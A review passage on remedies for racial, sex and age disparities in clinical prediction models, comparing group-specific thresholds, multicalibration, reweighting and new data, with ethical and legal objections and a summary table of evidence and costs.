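Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, compared several remedies on one model. The model uses an electrocardiogram, a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict whether a patient will develop heart failure within five years. The data came from 290,252 Stanford patients. Overall, AUROC was almost the same for every racial group, at 0.77 to 0.79. But among patients under 40, it was 0.69 for Black patients and 0.80 to 0.82 for the other groups, and the shortfall was mostly among Black women.

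Training a separate model for each racial group did not help, nor did training on equal numbers of patients from each group. Both methods give a model fewer patients to learn from, which could hide a benefit. Adding race, age and sex to the inputs did not significantly improve AUROC in any group. It somewhat narrowed the racial gap among young patients, but partly because predictions got worse for the other groups.

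The team then chose a threshold for each combination of race, sex and age to give the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The best common threshold for all groups was a risk of 20%. For Black women under 40, the best threshold was 15%, which raised their F1 score by 11 points and sensitivity by 21. For Black men over 80, a threshold of 10% raised F1 by 10 points and sensitivity by 27, but lowered PPV by one point.

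These gains are probably overstated. Kaur and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same recordings they used to measure the benefit, and a threshold chosen that way can never do worse than the common one on those recordings. When Afrose and colleagues chose group thresholds on one set of patients and tested them on another, sensitivity and PPV changed by less than 10 points in the larger groups, and results got worse in small ones, such as patients under 30. A small group has too few cases to identify its best threshold reliably.

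Changing the threshold does not change how a model ranks patients, so each group's AUROC stays the same. It only trades missed cases against false alarms. Suppose the scores of patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal spread. To catch 80% of cases, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 must flag about 36% of healthy patients, and one with an AUROC of 0.69 must flag about 56%. Young Black patients could have the same sensitivity as everyone else, but only with many more false alarms.

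Making both error rates equal is harder still. To do this, some threshold methods, including the one Wang and colleagues used, decide some cases at random, so two patients with identical records can get different answers. In their study, group thresholds cut the racial gap in false positive rates to between 0.6 and 3.1 points in three models, but left it at 19.9 points in a neural network. False positive rates sometimes rose in both groups while the gap between them shrank.

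The main ethical objection is that a group threshold treats two patients with the same predicted risk differently because of their race or sex. The objection is weaker when the predictions are wrong for one group. Kaur and colleagues found that their model underestimated risk in Black women, so a Black woman with a score of 15% may have the same true risk as a white woman with a score of 20%. A lower threshold for Black women would then treat patients with the same true risk alike. A lower threshold is harder to justify when the model's only fault is that it ranks patients within a group poorly.

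Race is also a poor basis for sorting patients. Wang and colleagues object to separate models for each race because racial categories are blurry and overlap, and because such models can suggest that social differences are biological. The same objections apply to race-specific thresholds, and a clinic using them would need a rule for patients of mixed or unrecorded race.

Setting thresholds openly by race also risks a legal challenge in the United States. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes, and a 2024 federal rule applies this explicitly to tools that support decisions about patient care. It is unclear whether correcting a known error in the scores would be a sufficient defence.

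### Correcting predictions for intersecting groups

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) reported better results than the Stanford benchmarks. The researchers predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, using 160,016 visits to the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data and 22,222 to a children's hospital. They tested two methods on groups defined by both race or ethnicity and gender.

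Multicalibration adjusts the predictions of a model that has already been trained. It divides each group's patients into bands by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each band with the actual admission rate. For example, if the predictions for Asian men in the 60% to 70% band average 65% but 72% of these men are admitted, it raises their predictions. It repeats this until the two figures differ by no more than one percentage point for every sizeable group. The other method trains the model to reduce the highest false negative rate of any group while keeping overall accuracy high.

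| Average across intersecting groups | Ordinary model | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Boston adults | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children's hospital | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, Boston adults | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate, children's hospital | 10.8% | 10.2% |

Overall AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary model's. Correcting for race and gender separately helped less, lowering the adults' calibration error only to 0.074. The average error within groups fell, so these improvements are not levelling down. But the main results omit each group's false positive rate, and the models may have missed fewer admissions partly because they flagged more patients.

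Lett and colleagues improved calibration and error rates at a threshold, but not the ranking of patients within groups. This is compatible with the findings of Pfohl and colleagues, who also saw a few gains in calibration. Lett and colleagues used simpler models too, which leave more systematic error to correct.

Doctors admitted white patients at 39% of visits and Black patients at 14%. If part of that difference reflects unequal treatment of equally ill patients, recalibration cannot correct it, because a model perfectly calibrated to predict admission would reproduce it.

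### What new data can add

New data can improve how well a model ranks patients by risk, while changing thresholds or recalibrating within a group leaves that ranking essentially unchanged. The clearest example is Zink and colleagues' diabetes model, which became much more sensitive for people who had trouble affording care once it included patients' own reports of their conditions. None of the training methods above produced a comparable gain without a likely rise in false alarms, although no study has compared them on the same patients.

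A fair test of a new representation would therefore compare it with a pooled model that has been trained on the same data and recalibrated within each group, with both models flagging the same share of patients. If the new representation still catches more cases in the worse-served group, it provides a benefit that additional data, recalibration and threshold changes cannot.

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence | Typical cost |
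|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty or constraint | The training objective | Across 25 combinations, penalties for equal error rates worsened predictions in nearly every group | Lower accuracy, often for everyone |
| Worst-group training | The weight of each group's error | Pfohl and colleagues found it rarely beat a pooled model on five tasks | More tuning, and no protection for unlabelled groups |
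| Separate models | Which patients each model learns from | No gain in AUROC for heart failure, and better calibration for two age groups at Stanford | Fewer patients per model |
| Balancing or reweighting | The mix of training patients | Al Noman and colleagues cut false alarms and kept sensitivity near 80% | Discarded data or missed cases, depending on the method |
| Double-prioritized sampling | The number of copies of one group's cases | Sensitivity for breast cancer deaths among Asian patients rose from 62% to 78% | Probably more false alarms, and a model to maintain for each group |
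| Group-specific thresholds | Who gets flagged | Sensitivity rose 21 points for young Black women, probably an overestimate | More false alarms, and ethical and legal objections |
| Multicalibration | Predicted risks within each group | Lett and colleagues cut calibration error by 22% to 28% in two hospitals | Needs group labels and reliable outcomes |
| New data | What the model knows about each patient | Survey answers raised sensitivity by 11 points for people who had trouble affording care | Time, money and patients' cooperation |
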